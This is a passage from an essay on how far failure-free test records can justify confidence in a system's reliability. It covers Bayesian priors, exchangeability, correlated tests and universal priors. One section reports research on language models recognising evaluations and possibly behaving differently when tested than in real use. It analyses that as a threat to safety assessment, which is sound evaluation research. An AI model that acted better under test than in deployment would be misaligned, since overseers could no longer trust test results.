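To find the chance that the next 1,000 uses all go well, divide the prior probability of 2,000 passes by the prior probability of 1,000 passes. The probability of *n* passes is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the prior:

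- Under the uniform prior it is 1/(*n* + 1), so the ratio is 1001/2001, or 0.500.
- Under Jeffreys' prior it is very close to 1/√(π*n*), so the ratio is about 1/√2, or 0.707.
- Under the log-uniform prior it is very close to (ln 10⁹ − H)/ln 10⁹, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Since ln 10⁹ is 20.72 and H is 7.49 for 1,000 tests and 8.18 for 2,000, the ratio is 12.54/13.24, or 0.948.

With the uniform prior, the posterior's 95% upper bound is the same 0.0030 as before. Under Jeffreys' prior, 2,000*p* has almost exactly the same posterior distribution as the square of a standard normal variable. The 95% point of that distribution is 1.96², or 3.84, so the bound is 3.84/2,000 = 0.0019. Under the log-uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰/*p*, and numerical integration gives a bound of 0.0004.

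| Prior | Prior chance of passing 1,000 tests | 95% upper bound on *p* after passing | Chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.001 | 0.0030 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.018 | 0.0019 | 29% |
| Log-uniform, from 10⁻⁹ to 1 | 0.64 | 0.0004 | 5% |

These differences could easily decide whether a system is approved. Suppose a regulator asks for 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 use in 1,000. Given the same test record, the assessor's credence in that claim is 63% under the uniform prior, 84% under Jeffreys' and 98% under the log-uniform, so the system meets the requirement only under the last.

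The priors give different results because they assign very different credences to the system being extremely reliable. The credence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 is 0.0001 under the uniform prior, 0.006 under Jeffreys' and 0.56 under the log-uniform. An assessor who uses the log-uniform prior begins by thinking it more likely than not that the system is that reliable, so this prior hardly expresses ignorance.

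The disagreement is greatest when no failures have occurred. If the system had failed 10 of its 1,000 tests, the estimated chance of failure on the next use would be 0.0110 under the uniform prior, 0.0105 under Jeffreys' and 0.0100 under the log-uniform, so the choice of prior would hardly matter. A longer record without failures doesn't remove the disagreement in this way. After a million passes, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is still 50% under the uniform prior, 29% under Jeffreys' and 11% under the log-uniform. The bounds on *p* shrink as testing continues, but people usually want to rely on a system for longer when it has a longer record.

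Carnap's later work on logical probability produced a similar range of answers, because his axioms do not fix λ, a positive number that measures how slowly the assessor learns. When there are two possible results, his formula gives a probability of (λ/2)/(*n* + λ) that the next use fails after *n* passes. Setting λ to 2 gives the uniform prior's prediction, setting it to 1 gives Jeffreys', and a very large λ keeps the prediction near 1/2.

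### Stopping rules, improper priors and the choice of symmetry

Jeffreys' prior can depend on when the testers planned to stop. Two teams might each record 1,000 passes followed by one failure, one having planned to run 1,001 tests and the other to continue until the first failure. The likelihood is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ in both cases, so with a shared prior they would reach the same posterior. But Fisher information averages over results that might have occurred, and these depend on the plan. A team that stops at the first failure runs 1/*p* tests on average, so its Fisher information is 1/[*p*²(1 − *p*)] and its Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/[*p*√(1 − *p*)]. The estimated chance of failure on the next use is then 1.5/1002, or 0.0015, for the team with the fixed plan and 1/1001.5, or 0.0010, for the team that stopped at the failure.

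Many Bayesians find it unacceptable that a reference prior depends on the experiment, since the system is the same whatever the testers intended. Defenders can answer that these priors describe how much a particular experiment could add to what we know, so they should vary with the experiment. That answer is consistent, but it means the prior no longer represents anyone's opinion of the system before testing.

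The prior of the team that stops at the first failure is also improper, which means its total is infinite and it gives no actual probabilities. Often this does no harm, because the posterior has a finite total once some data are in, as it does here after a failure. But if the team pauses after 1,000 passes, the posterior still has an infinite total near *p* = 0, and the team has no credence to report. A log-uniform prior that runs down to zero has the same defect, which is why the comparison above needed a lowest value. The chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses depends on that value. It is 11% if the prior starts at one in a million and 3.4% if it starts at one in a trillion. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that applying Bayes' theorem to improper priors is "not obviously justifiable", and one aim of their work is to establish when it is legitimate.

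Jaynes's method requires a choice of symmetry, and a problem can have more symmetries than any one prior can satisfy. Van Fraassen's example is a 10 cc mixture of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least 5 cc is water is 0.27 if the prior is flat in the logarithm of the proportion of water, but 0.5 if it is flat in the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water. A logarithmic prior gives the same answers for lengths and areas, but not for a proportion and a ratio. Jaynes accepted that the ambiguity remains in this case.

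Pass/fail tests have the same problem. The log-uniform prior in the comparison was flat in the logarithm of the failure probability, but an assessor could just as well make it flat in the logarithm of the success probability, again from one in a billion to 1. After 1,000 passes, the 95% bound on *p* would then be 0.0030, and the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses would be 50% instead of 5%. The uniform prior gives the same bound and the same 50% chance.

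Physicists could not have learned from the principle of indifference which arrangements of particles are equally likely. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we treat the four ways of assigning labelled particles to states as equally likely, the probability of finding both in the same state is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three equally likely possibilities, and the probability is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the method that gives 2/3 here, electrons follow the one that gives 0, and no known particles follow the one that gives 1/2.

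### What objective Bayesians reply

Symmetry arguments sometimes lead to correct predictions. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon calculated the probability that a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines, two needle lengths apart, would land across a line. He treated all angles and distances as equally likely and got 1/π, which experiments have closely matched. Treating all heights of the needle's tip, instead of all angles, as equally likely would give a different answer, but that answer would change if we rotated the lines, which should make no difference. Van Fraassen accepts this but points out that the model of how needles fall contains assumptions that might have been false. Models of how systems under test fail also contain such assumptions, and we usually know less about those failures than about how needles fall.

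A more modest defence treats formal priors as conventions. According to Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Jeffreys first saw such priors as the unique representation of ignorance but came to think that people should choose them by agreement. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, urges statisticians to trust formal objective methods and to be more wary of casual ones. Bernardo takes a similar view in a conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla, who asked whether people who use such priors are really honest Bayesians. He would not call them dishonest, but said that too often they are not fully aware of the implications.

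Using a conventional prior prevents an assessor from choosing one to suit the result, and it makes reports from different laboratories comparable. But "95% confident under Jeffreys' prior" is then a standardised score, not a reason to be 95% confident that a system is safe. Kass and Wasserman also regard the problems with these priors as serious, especially when samples are small. Even after a thousand tests with no failures, the three conventional priors give answers that range from 5% to 50%.

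### Indifference over grue-like descriptions

All the priors in the comparison share a model in which the chance of failure is constant. The principle of indifference can't justify that model, because the principle applies equally well to grue-like descriptions. Neth (2026) shows this in *Gruesome predictions* with two emeralds, each green or blue. One way to be indifferent is to give equal credence to each possible number of green emeralds. Two greens, two blues and one of each then get 1/3 each, and each order of the mixed pair gets 1/6. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green rises from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2), which is 2/3.

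An emerald is grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. We know no more about the number of grue emeralds than about the number of green ones, so we could instead spread credence evenly over the possible numbers of grue emeralds. The sequences green-blue and blue-green then get probability 1/3 each, while green-green and blue-blue get 1/6 each. Under this prior, seeing a green emerald first lowers the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3. Neth points out that this prior is not biased towards either colour, since each emerald initially has a 1/2 chance of being green.

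If a system has passed all 1,000 of its tests, an assessor who is indifferent over the number of passes puts the chance of failure on the next use at 1/1002. Suppose a second assessor keeps the labels "pass" and "fail" for the first 1,000 results, swaps them for every later one, and is indifferent over the number of passes under the new labels. This assessor has also seen 1,000 passes, and so expects the next result to be labelled "pass" with probability 1001/1002. Because the labels are swapped from that result onwards, this is a 1001/1002 probability that the system will fail.

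Jeffreys' rule doesn't help here. It gives the same prior however we rewrite the failure probability *p*, but only within a model in which *p* is constant. We could instead assume that the chance of a "pass" under the new labels is constant and apply Jeffreys' rule to that. The resulting prior is just as invariant, and after 1,000 passes it gives an even higher probability of failure, 0.9995. To rule this out, an assessor has to argue that tests and later uses are alike under the ordinary labels, not the new ones.

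### Norton's argument that no starting point is neutral

Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that these difficulties all arise because no truly neutral starting point can exist, in probability theory or in any other calculus of induction. A calculus of induction is a system of rules for calculating how strongly one proposition supports another.

He begins by saying that a complete calculus would have to work out every degree of support within some large set of propositions without taking any inductive judgements from outside. It could then use only the logical relations among the propositions. Every fully specific possibility has the same logical relations as any other, and because of this symmetry, the calculus has to treat them all alike. So the support B gives to A can depend only on how many of these possibilities there are for each combination of A and B being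 true or false.

Norton then adds a requirement of stability, that degrees of support should eventually settle down as we describe the possibilities in finer detail. He illustrates the conflict with a search for an art thief who is in Boston, New York or Philadelphia. With 10 possible hiding places in each city, the probability that the thief is in Boston is 10/30, or 1/3. If we divide Boston into 1,000 hiding places and leave the other cities alone, that probability becomes 1000/1020, or 98%. If we divide New York this way instead, it falls to about 1%. However detailed the description already is, another round of uneven division can change the answer again. The only calculus that avoids this is a trivial one where all degrees of support tend to the same value and evidence makes no difference.

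The police could refuse to divide Boston further, or give the hiding places unequal weight. Norton agrees that either would solve the problem, but both rely on knowledge about thieves and cities that did not come from the calculus. A subjective prior also breaks the symmetry, but he says the posterior then mixes evidence with opinion, and no formula that meets his requirements can separate the two.

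An objective Bayesian could reject the demand for completeness. Jaynes asked for a list of symmetries and Bernardo for a model and an experiment, so neither claimed to derive a prior without assumptions. Norton's argument doesn't refute these more modest methods, and he accepts the use of probability wherever the facts of a subject support it. His argument does rule out fixing the prior for a tested system by logic and ignorance alone. The assessor also needs facts about the system and its use, such as how it was built and what makes later uses resemble the tests, and has to defend those facts on other grounds.

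## Treating tested and untested cases as alike

Every calculation so far in which 1,000 passes lowered the expected chance of failure assumed that the same fixed failure probability applies to the tests and to later use. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that an assessor can arrive at this model without mentioning an unknown probability. The assessor only has to judge that the order of the results doesn't affect how probable they are, however long the series becomes.

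### Exchangeability and independence

Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the results of *n* uses of a system, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. An assessor treats these results as exchangeable if

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = y₁, …, Xₙ = yₙ)

whenever y₁, …, yₙ is a reordering of x₁, …, xₙ. The probability of a sequence then depends only on how many failures it contains. Laplace's uniform prior has this property. It gives probability 1/20 to every sequence of four tests with exactly one failure. If the failure comes second, the four steps multiply to 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, and if it comes last they multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5.

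Results are independent if learning some of them leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. Under Laplace's prior, one pass raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, so the results are exchangeable but not independent. Results can also be independent without being exchangeable. Suppose a part wears out, so that the chance of failure is 1% on the first use and 2% on the second, whatever happened on the first. The results are independent, but a failure followed by a pass has probability 0.0098, while a pass followed by a failure has probability 0.0198. An assessor who hopes to learn from tests cannot regard them as independent in this sense. Statisticians who call tests independent usually mean that the tests would be independent if we knew the failure probability.

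*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that, for de Finetti, exchangeability expresses what an assessor knows and is not a physical property of the results. An engineer who has read the code and found an expiry date will not treat results from before and after that date as exchangeable, but a colleague who has seen only the pass record might.

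Exchangeability alone does not justify expecting future results to resemble past ones. Suppose a batch of 1,001 devices contains exactly one defective device, with nothing to indicate which. The defective one is equally likely to be anywhere in the testing order, so the results are exchangeable. But if the first 1,000 devices pass, the last is certain to fail.

### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's representation theorem rules out cases like the defective batch by considering a series that could continue forever. If every finite part of the series is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of *n* results with *k* failures has probability

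P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(*p*)

An assessor would use this same formula if they believed that the system has a fixed but unknown failure probability *p*, that the results are independent given *p*, and that μ is the prior over *p*. So the judgement of symmetry commits the assessor to that model. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) describes the two assumptions as logically equivalent. The theorem also lets us define *p* from the results alone, as the limit that the proportion of failures approaches, with probability 1, as the series grows. The prior μ is then the assessor's distribution for that limit.

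Drawing balls from urns shows why the theorem holds. If we know that *N* exchangeable results include *k* failures, every order of those results is equally probable, as if we drew all the balls, one at a time, from an urn with *k* black balls and *N* − *k* white ones. Since the assessor does not know *k*, their opinion is a weighted mixture of *N* + 1 such urns. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) calls this the finite version of the theorem. When the urn is very large compared with the sample, removing a ball hardly changes the proportions, so the draws behave almost like tosses of a biased coin. The mixture of urns then becomes a mixture of coins, weighted by μ.

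The formula can fail for a short series. For example, no mixture of coins reproduces the batch with exactly one defective device. But *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) explains that the formula holds approximately for the first results in a much longer exchangeable series. That is usually the situation when 1,000 tests come before millions of uses.

Exchangeability also gives a short formula for the next result. Let ω₀ be the assessor's initial probability that the first 1,001 results contain no failures, and ω₁ the probability that they contain exactly one. A single failure is equally likely to fall anywhere, so 1,000 passes followed by a failure has probability ω₁/1,001. If *R* = ω₁/ω₀, the chance of a failure after 1,000 passes is

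(ω₁/1,001) / (ω₁/1,001 + ω₀) = *R* / (1,001 + *R*)

Laplace's assessor considers one failure as probable as none, so *R* = 1 and the chance that the next use fails is 1/1,002. For that chance to be 1/2, the assessor must have considered one failure 1,001 times as probable as none. Extreme pessimism about the next use is therefore hard to sustain, though not incoherent, for an assessor who judges the uses exchangeable.

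Exchangeability still allows a wide range of opinions. The prior that puts half the credence on "never fails" makes the results exchangeable, as Laplace's does, yet their predictions differ a thousandfold. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the "never fails" prior to a paper Haldane published in 1932, seven years before the Jeffreys proposal discussed earlier.

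Zabell regards the theorem as a rare success against a deep philosophical problem, Hume's problem of induction. Anyone who judges past and future results to be exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble those in a long enough record. He calls this solution qualitative because the numbers can vary from person to person. It also requires a prior that puts some probability on values of *p* near the observed frequency. An assessor who is certain that *p* is 1/2 satisfies exchangeability but will expect a frequency of 1/2 whatever the record.

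Hume could accept all of this and still ask why anyone should judge past and future cases exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem does not answer that question, but makes it much clearer. Earlier writers had supported induction with principles such as the uniformity of nature, which are too vague to calculate with. With exchangeability, we can state exactly which symmetry we need and look for evidence about it.

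### Carnap's continuum and the choice of λ

Some philosophers hoped that further symmetries would narrow down μ. The English logician W. E. Johnson, who stated a version of exchangeability in 1924, later added what is now called the sufficientness postulate. Under this postulate, if tests have several possible types of result, the probability that the next result is of a given type can depend only on how many tests there have been and how many had that type of result.

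From this postulate Johnson derived a family of prediction rules that Carnap later developed as his "continuum of inductive methods". If *nᵢ* of the first *n* results were of type *i*, and γᵢ was the initial probability of that type, then

P(next result is of type *i*) = (*nᵢ* + λγᵢ) / (*n* + λ)

In Johnson's version the initial probabilities are all equal. The formula is a weighted average of the observed proportion and the initial probability, and λ works like a number of imaginary earlier tests in which results had occurred in their initial proportions. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% chance of failure and sees 1,000 passes:

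| λ | Chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Infinite | 0.01 |

At λ = 0 the prediction equals the observed frequency, so a single pass would make the assessor certain that the system will pass next time. At infinite λ, no amount of testing changes the initial 1%. Almost nobody would defend either extreme, but the answers at λ = 1 and λ = 10,000 still differ by a factor of about 900.

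The postulates don't determine a value of λ. Groves (2015) writes in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!* that Carnap saw the choice of an inductive system as fundamentally practical and aimed to state inductive assumptions precisely enough to be useful. That aim is reasonable for a logician, but in a safety assessment somebody has to choose λ, and a developer who wants approval has a reason to prefer a small value. A regulator could fix the value for everyone, but it would have the same limits as any other conventional prior.

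The sufficientness postulate is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose tests can end in a pass, a minor fault or a serious fault, and two systems have equally many serious faults in 1,000 tests. The postulate gives both the same predicted chance of a serious fault, even if one had 100 minor faults and the other had none. Engineers who treat near misses as warnings would reject that. For pass/fail results the postulate adds no constraint, because the number of passes already fixes the number of failures. Paris, in *An Observation on Carnap's Continuum and Stochastic Independencies*, therefore derives the continuum only for languages with at least two predicates, which can describe at least four types of case. Haldane's prior is exchangeable but does not belong to the continuum, so an assessor who tests only for passes and failures needs some further reason to use Carnap's formula.

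### Delayed failures are excluded, not refuted

Under the delayed-failure hypothesis, a system passes its first 1,000 tests and fails every later one. This hypothesis gives probability 1 to 1,000 passes followed by a failure and probability 0 to a failure followed by 1,000 passes. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal.

An assessor with even a little credence in the hypothesis will usually break the symmetry. Suppose they give it credence 0.01 and otherwise believe in a constant failure probability of 0.0001. Then 1,000 passes followed by a failure has probability 0.0101, while a failure followed by 1,000 passes has probability 0.00009, less than a hundredth as much.

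Conversely, an assessor who assumes exchangeability must give such hypotheses almost no credence. One such hypothesis predicts 1,000 passes followed by 1,000 failures. There are about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ possible orders of 1,000 passes and 1,000 failures, and exchangeability makes them all equally probable. The predicted order therefore has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ before anyone runs a test. In an endless exchangeable series, the hypothesis that all later uses fail has probability zero. The same reasoning excludes a system that always passes when tested and always fails in use. So if an assessor who assumes exchangeability reports that delayed failure is very improbable, that conclusion comes entirely from the assumption, not from the 1,000 passes.

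Many ordinary judgements violate exchangeability too. Zabell points out that sunrises are not exchangeable for most people. The sun is unlikely to rise tomorrow and not the day after, but it is far less likely to fail to rise tomorrow and then rise the day after. Similarly, a machine that stays broken once it fails may well pass one test and fail the next, but it could pass after failing only if someone repaired it.

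### Partial exchangeability

De Finetti also described a weaker judgement for cases of different kinds. Results are partially exchangeable if reordering them within each kind makes no difference, although swapping results between kinds might. An assessor can apply this to tests and real uses. Let *s* be the failure probability under test and *u* the failure probability in use. A particular record with *k* failures in *n* tests and *j* failures in *m* uses then has probability

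∫∫ *s*ᵏ(1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *u*ʲ(1 − *u*)ᵐ⁻ʲ dμ(*s*, *u*)

The prior μ now covers pairs of values, and full exchangeability is the special case in which the assessor is certain that *s* = *u*. When the two settings may differ, it is more honest to start with a prior over pairs, because the assessor must then state how strongly one setting bears on the other.

Suppose an assessor has credence 0.9 that *s* and *u* are equal and credence 0.1 that they are unrelated, with a uniform prior on each. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next use fails is about 0.05, and more clean tests would barely lower it. But 100 clean real uses would raise the credence that *s* and *u* are equal to 0.999 and lower the chance of failure to about 0.0009.

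That large effect comes partly from the uniform prior on *u*, which makes 100 passes in real use improbable. If the rival hypothesis were that the system fails in 1% of real uses, 100 passes would multiply the odds in favour of equality by only about 2.5. Small samples from real use can reveal a large gap between testing and use, but not a modest one.

### Correlated tests

Exchangeability can fail among the tests themselves. The statistical model that Salako and Zhao use has two unknowns, the failure probability *p* and the chance *r* that one failure is immediately followed by another. If *r* = *p*, the results are independent given *p*, and if *r* is larger, failures cluster together and so do passes. The probability of *n* passes in a row is

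(1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *r*)*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻¹

These results are not exchangeable, because two failures in a row are more probable than two failures far apart. They are partially exchangeable in another sense, because the probability of a sequence depends only on its first result and on how many times each kind of result follows itself or another kind.

Clustering greatly weakens the evidence from a clean record. For a system that fails on 1% of uses, the chance of passing 1,000 tests is:

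| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.00004 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the system repeats its first result forever, so further tests add no information. This possibility causes the result described earlier, in which worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. Doubts about negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, had no apparent effect in Salako and Zhao's analysis. An unreliable system of that kind would be unlikely to get through a long run of tests without failing.

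*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) describes several physical causes of clustering. Successive inputs may stay in the region that causes failures, as when an aircraft flies through worsening weather. A first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Passes can also cluster for reasons unrelated to reliability, such as unusually easy tests or a scoring procedure that misses failures.

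The 2023 paper also finds that, in some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with some. This can happen in the model because one hypothesis is that the system repeats its first result forever. An isolated failure among passes rules out that hypothesis, but a perfect record does not. The finding concerns the worst case that an assessor's stated beliefs allow, and it does not mean that failures usually raise confidence. The same paper finds that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support a claim.

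How much this matters in practice depends on the system. Salako and Zhao consider independence reasonable when calls on a system are rare and both the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Their preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence matter much less to an assessor who already assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

### Records that leave out part of what happened

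Data from real use remove the need to infer behaviour in service from test results, but the records may still misrepresent how a system behaves. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to allow an automated car's planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Many records show only that a failure occurred, which treats the two kinds as interchangeable.

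Salako and Muhammad find that the missing detail makes no difference to their worst-case confidence when no failures are on record, but can make a large difference after a single failure. In one illustrative scenario, a monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that it meets its target, and then fails once. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that something failed. If the assessor who knows the kind of failure cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, no number of correct decisions is enough.

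An assessor can follow a cautious method and still reach an optimistic conclusion, because the record omits the detail that would have caused concern. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split of the unclassified failures between the two kinds, and reporting the lowest. Their numbers come from constructed scenarios, not from vehicles on the road, so they show that the problem can be severe but not how often it is.

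Some of the missing information is hard to recover. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the result depends on a model of the other road users.

Recorded decisions can also come from a different mix of conditions than later ones. Suppose a monitor fails on 1 in 10,000 decisions by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 5% of the recorded decisions were at night, the average failure rate is about 0.0006. If half of later decisions are at night, it is about 0.005, more than eight times as high. The recorded decisions may be exchangeable with each other and still not be exchangeable with later ones. Salako and Muhammad define each claim for a particular slice of operation, such as dry urban roads by day within a narrow speed range.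 They limit their results to periods without significant software updates or changes in the environment.

### AI models that can recognise tests

The differences between tests and use matter more if the system can detect them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. Each model read records from a collection of 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about which kind it was reading.

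Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed-source models, the newest one tested had the highest AUROC.

Li and colleagues investigated a weakness in their own measurement. About 11% of the variation in scores on records of real use depended on which AI model had written the replies, so the tested models may have been partly recognising a writing style rather than real use. After a partial correction for this, they still did much better than chance.

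Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose internals are open to researchers. In every model, a simple linear measure of internal activity could separate evaluation from other contexts, with a best AUROC above 0.7.

Other researchers count how often models mention in their written reasoning that they may be being tested. In 2025 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the developer OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the developer Anthropic in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own test environments. These figures come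 from different models and tests, so they do not form a trend. They are also lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it need not. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

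If a model's behaviour depends only on whether it takes a situation to be real, imperfect recognition limits how misleading the tests can be. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 times when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it takes it to be a test. If it mistakes 10% of tests for real use and correctly recognises 80% of real uses, it fails in 1 in 10,000 tests and 8 in 10,000 real uses. The tests understate the failure rate by a factor of eight, but enough of them would still reveal failures. A model that never mistook a test for real use would show no failures in any number of tests. Better recognition therefore makes exchangeability a riskier assumption, even if nobody has observed a difference in behaviour.

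### Evidence that supports exchangeability

Random sampling gives the most direct support for treating tested and untested cases as alike. If an assessor picks 1,000 cases by lottery from a fixed pool of a million real uses, every order of selection is equally probable. The assessor does not need to believe that the cases resemble each other, because hard and easy cases have the same chance of being picked.

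Sampling justifies a conclusion only about the pool the cases were drawn from, and only if checking a case does not change how the system handles it. Sampling also does not determine the prior over the number of failures in the pool. If every number of failures is equally probable beforehand, then after 1,000 sampled cases pass, the probability that all million cases are free of failure is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. An assessor who initially gave a 50% probability to there being no failures would reach a probability much higher than 0.1% from the same sample.

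Where sampling from real use is too dangerous or comes too late, testers can instead match its conditions, using the same software version, kinds of input and surroundings. They can then check whether the system could still detect any difference. A score near 0.5 on a benchmark like that of Li and colleagues would remove one reason to expect different behaviour, but it would not rule out a cue that the questions failed to reveal.

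Test cases are hard to match to real use. One proposed method takes real conversations, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model still affected the scores after they had removed and regenerated up to nine messages.

Knowing how a system works can support exchangeability where matching cannot. The program described earlier, which has no clock and no memory of past runs, is an example if its inputs are the same in testing and service. For an AI model, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, that is evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test, although the researchers may have suppressed only part of the relevant activity.

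In 1847 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan made a similar point about Laplace's rule, in a passage that Wagenmakers and colleagues quote. He regarded the probabilities from pure counting as minimums that other knowledge could raise. Someone who already believes, from wide experience, that uniform laws govern a phenomenon may learn as much from one new instance as from many. An engineer who trusts a reset circuit because of experience with other circuits and machines reasons this way, and has to judge that this circuit is like them.

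## Universal priors based on computability and simplicity

An assessor who treats results as exchangeable excludes almost every pattern in them before the first test. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, instead proposed a prior that gives some weight to every pattern a computer program could generate, and more to patterns with shorter programs. Some advocates think this largely ends the freedom to choose a prior. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes it as an essentially unique solution, suitable for every problem of induction.

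### From a list of programs to a prediction

A test record can be written as a string of 0s for passes and 1s for failures. A hypothesis gives a probability to every possible string, and it is computable if some program can calculate those probabilities as precisely as we like. Computable hypotheses include a constant failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a fault on every seventh use, and a breakdown after test 1,000. Every program is a finite text, so the computable hypotheses can be put in a single infinite list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

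Each hypothesis then gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. A length of 10 bits gives a weight of about 1/1,000, and 20 bits gives about 1/1,000,000. To keep the total from exceeding 1, we use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. A program's weight is then the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, and the chances add up to at most 1 because a single series of tosses can produce at most one program.

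The universal prior gives a record *x* the weighted average of the probabilities from all the hypotheses:

M(*x*) = *w*₁P₁(*x*) + *w*₂P₂(*x*) + *w*₃P₃(*x*) + …

The probability that the next use fails is M(*x* followed by 1) / M(*x*). This is ordinary conditionalisation.

To see why the predictions improve, suppose the system follows a fixed pattern whose program is 20 bits long. That hypothesis gives the actual record probability 1, so M gives the record a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, however long it grows. M's probability for the whole record is also the product of the probabilities it gave to each result in turn. If M had given 21 of those results a probability of 1/2 or less, the product would be at most 2⁻²¹, which is too low. So M can give at most 20 results a probability of 1/2 or less. The number of such results is also limited for any other threshold below 1, so the probability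 M gives to the actual next result tends to 1.

If the true source involves chance, M still assigns every record a probability of at least the source's weight times the probability the source assigns to that record. M's predictions therefore converge to the true chances with probability 1. Hutter also shows that the expected total error, suitably measured, is at most K × ln 2, where K is the length of the source's program.

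All of this assumes that the true source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, consider the assumption mild, because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption and is hard to evaluate. He finds it more natural to restrict our prediction methods instead, since any method we can use must be computable. M would then be universal in another sense, because its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant.

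### Putnam's diagonal argument

That second reading conflicts with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam held that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any computable predictor of pass/fail results, there is a computable sequence whose pattern it never detects. A program can build this sequence one result at a time. At each step, it runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds whichever result the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less, or a pass if both have probability exactly 1/2. The program needs only the predictor's own program and a comparison with 1/2, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the actual next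 result a probability above 1/2.

For Laplace's rule, the construction gives a simple sequence in which passes and failures alternate forever. Before any tests, the rule gives each result probability 1/2, so the first result is a pass. The probability of a failure is now 1/3, so the second result is a failure. Both probabilities are then 1/2 again, so the third result is a pass, and the pattern repeats. Laplace's rule never gives the next result in this sequence a probability above 1/2. For a more sophisticated predictor the sequence may be much more complicated, but one always exists. A system that followed it would fail every time the predictor gave a pass a probability above 1/2.

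M converges on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. The difficulty is in listing the hypotheses. We can list all programs, but no program can pick out exactly those that calculate a complete set of probabilities, because some programs run forever without answering and no general method identifies them.

### Levin's larger class

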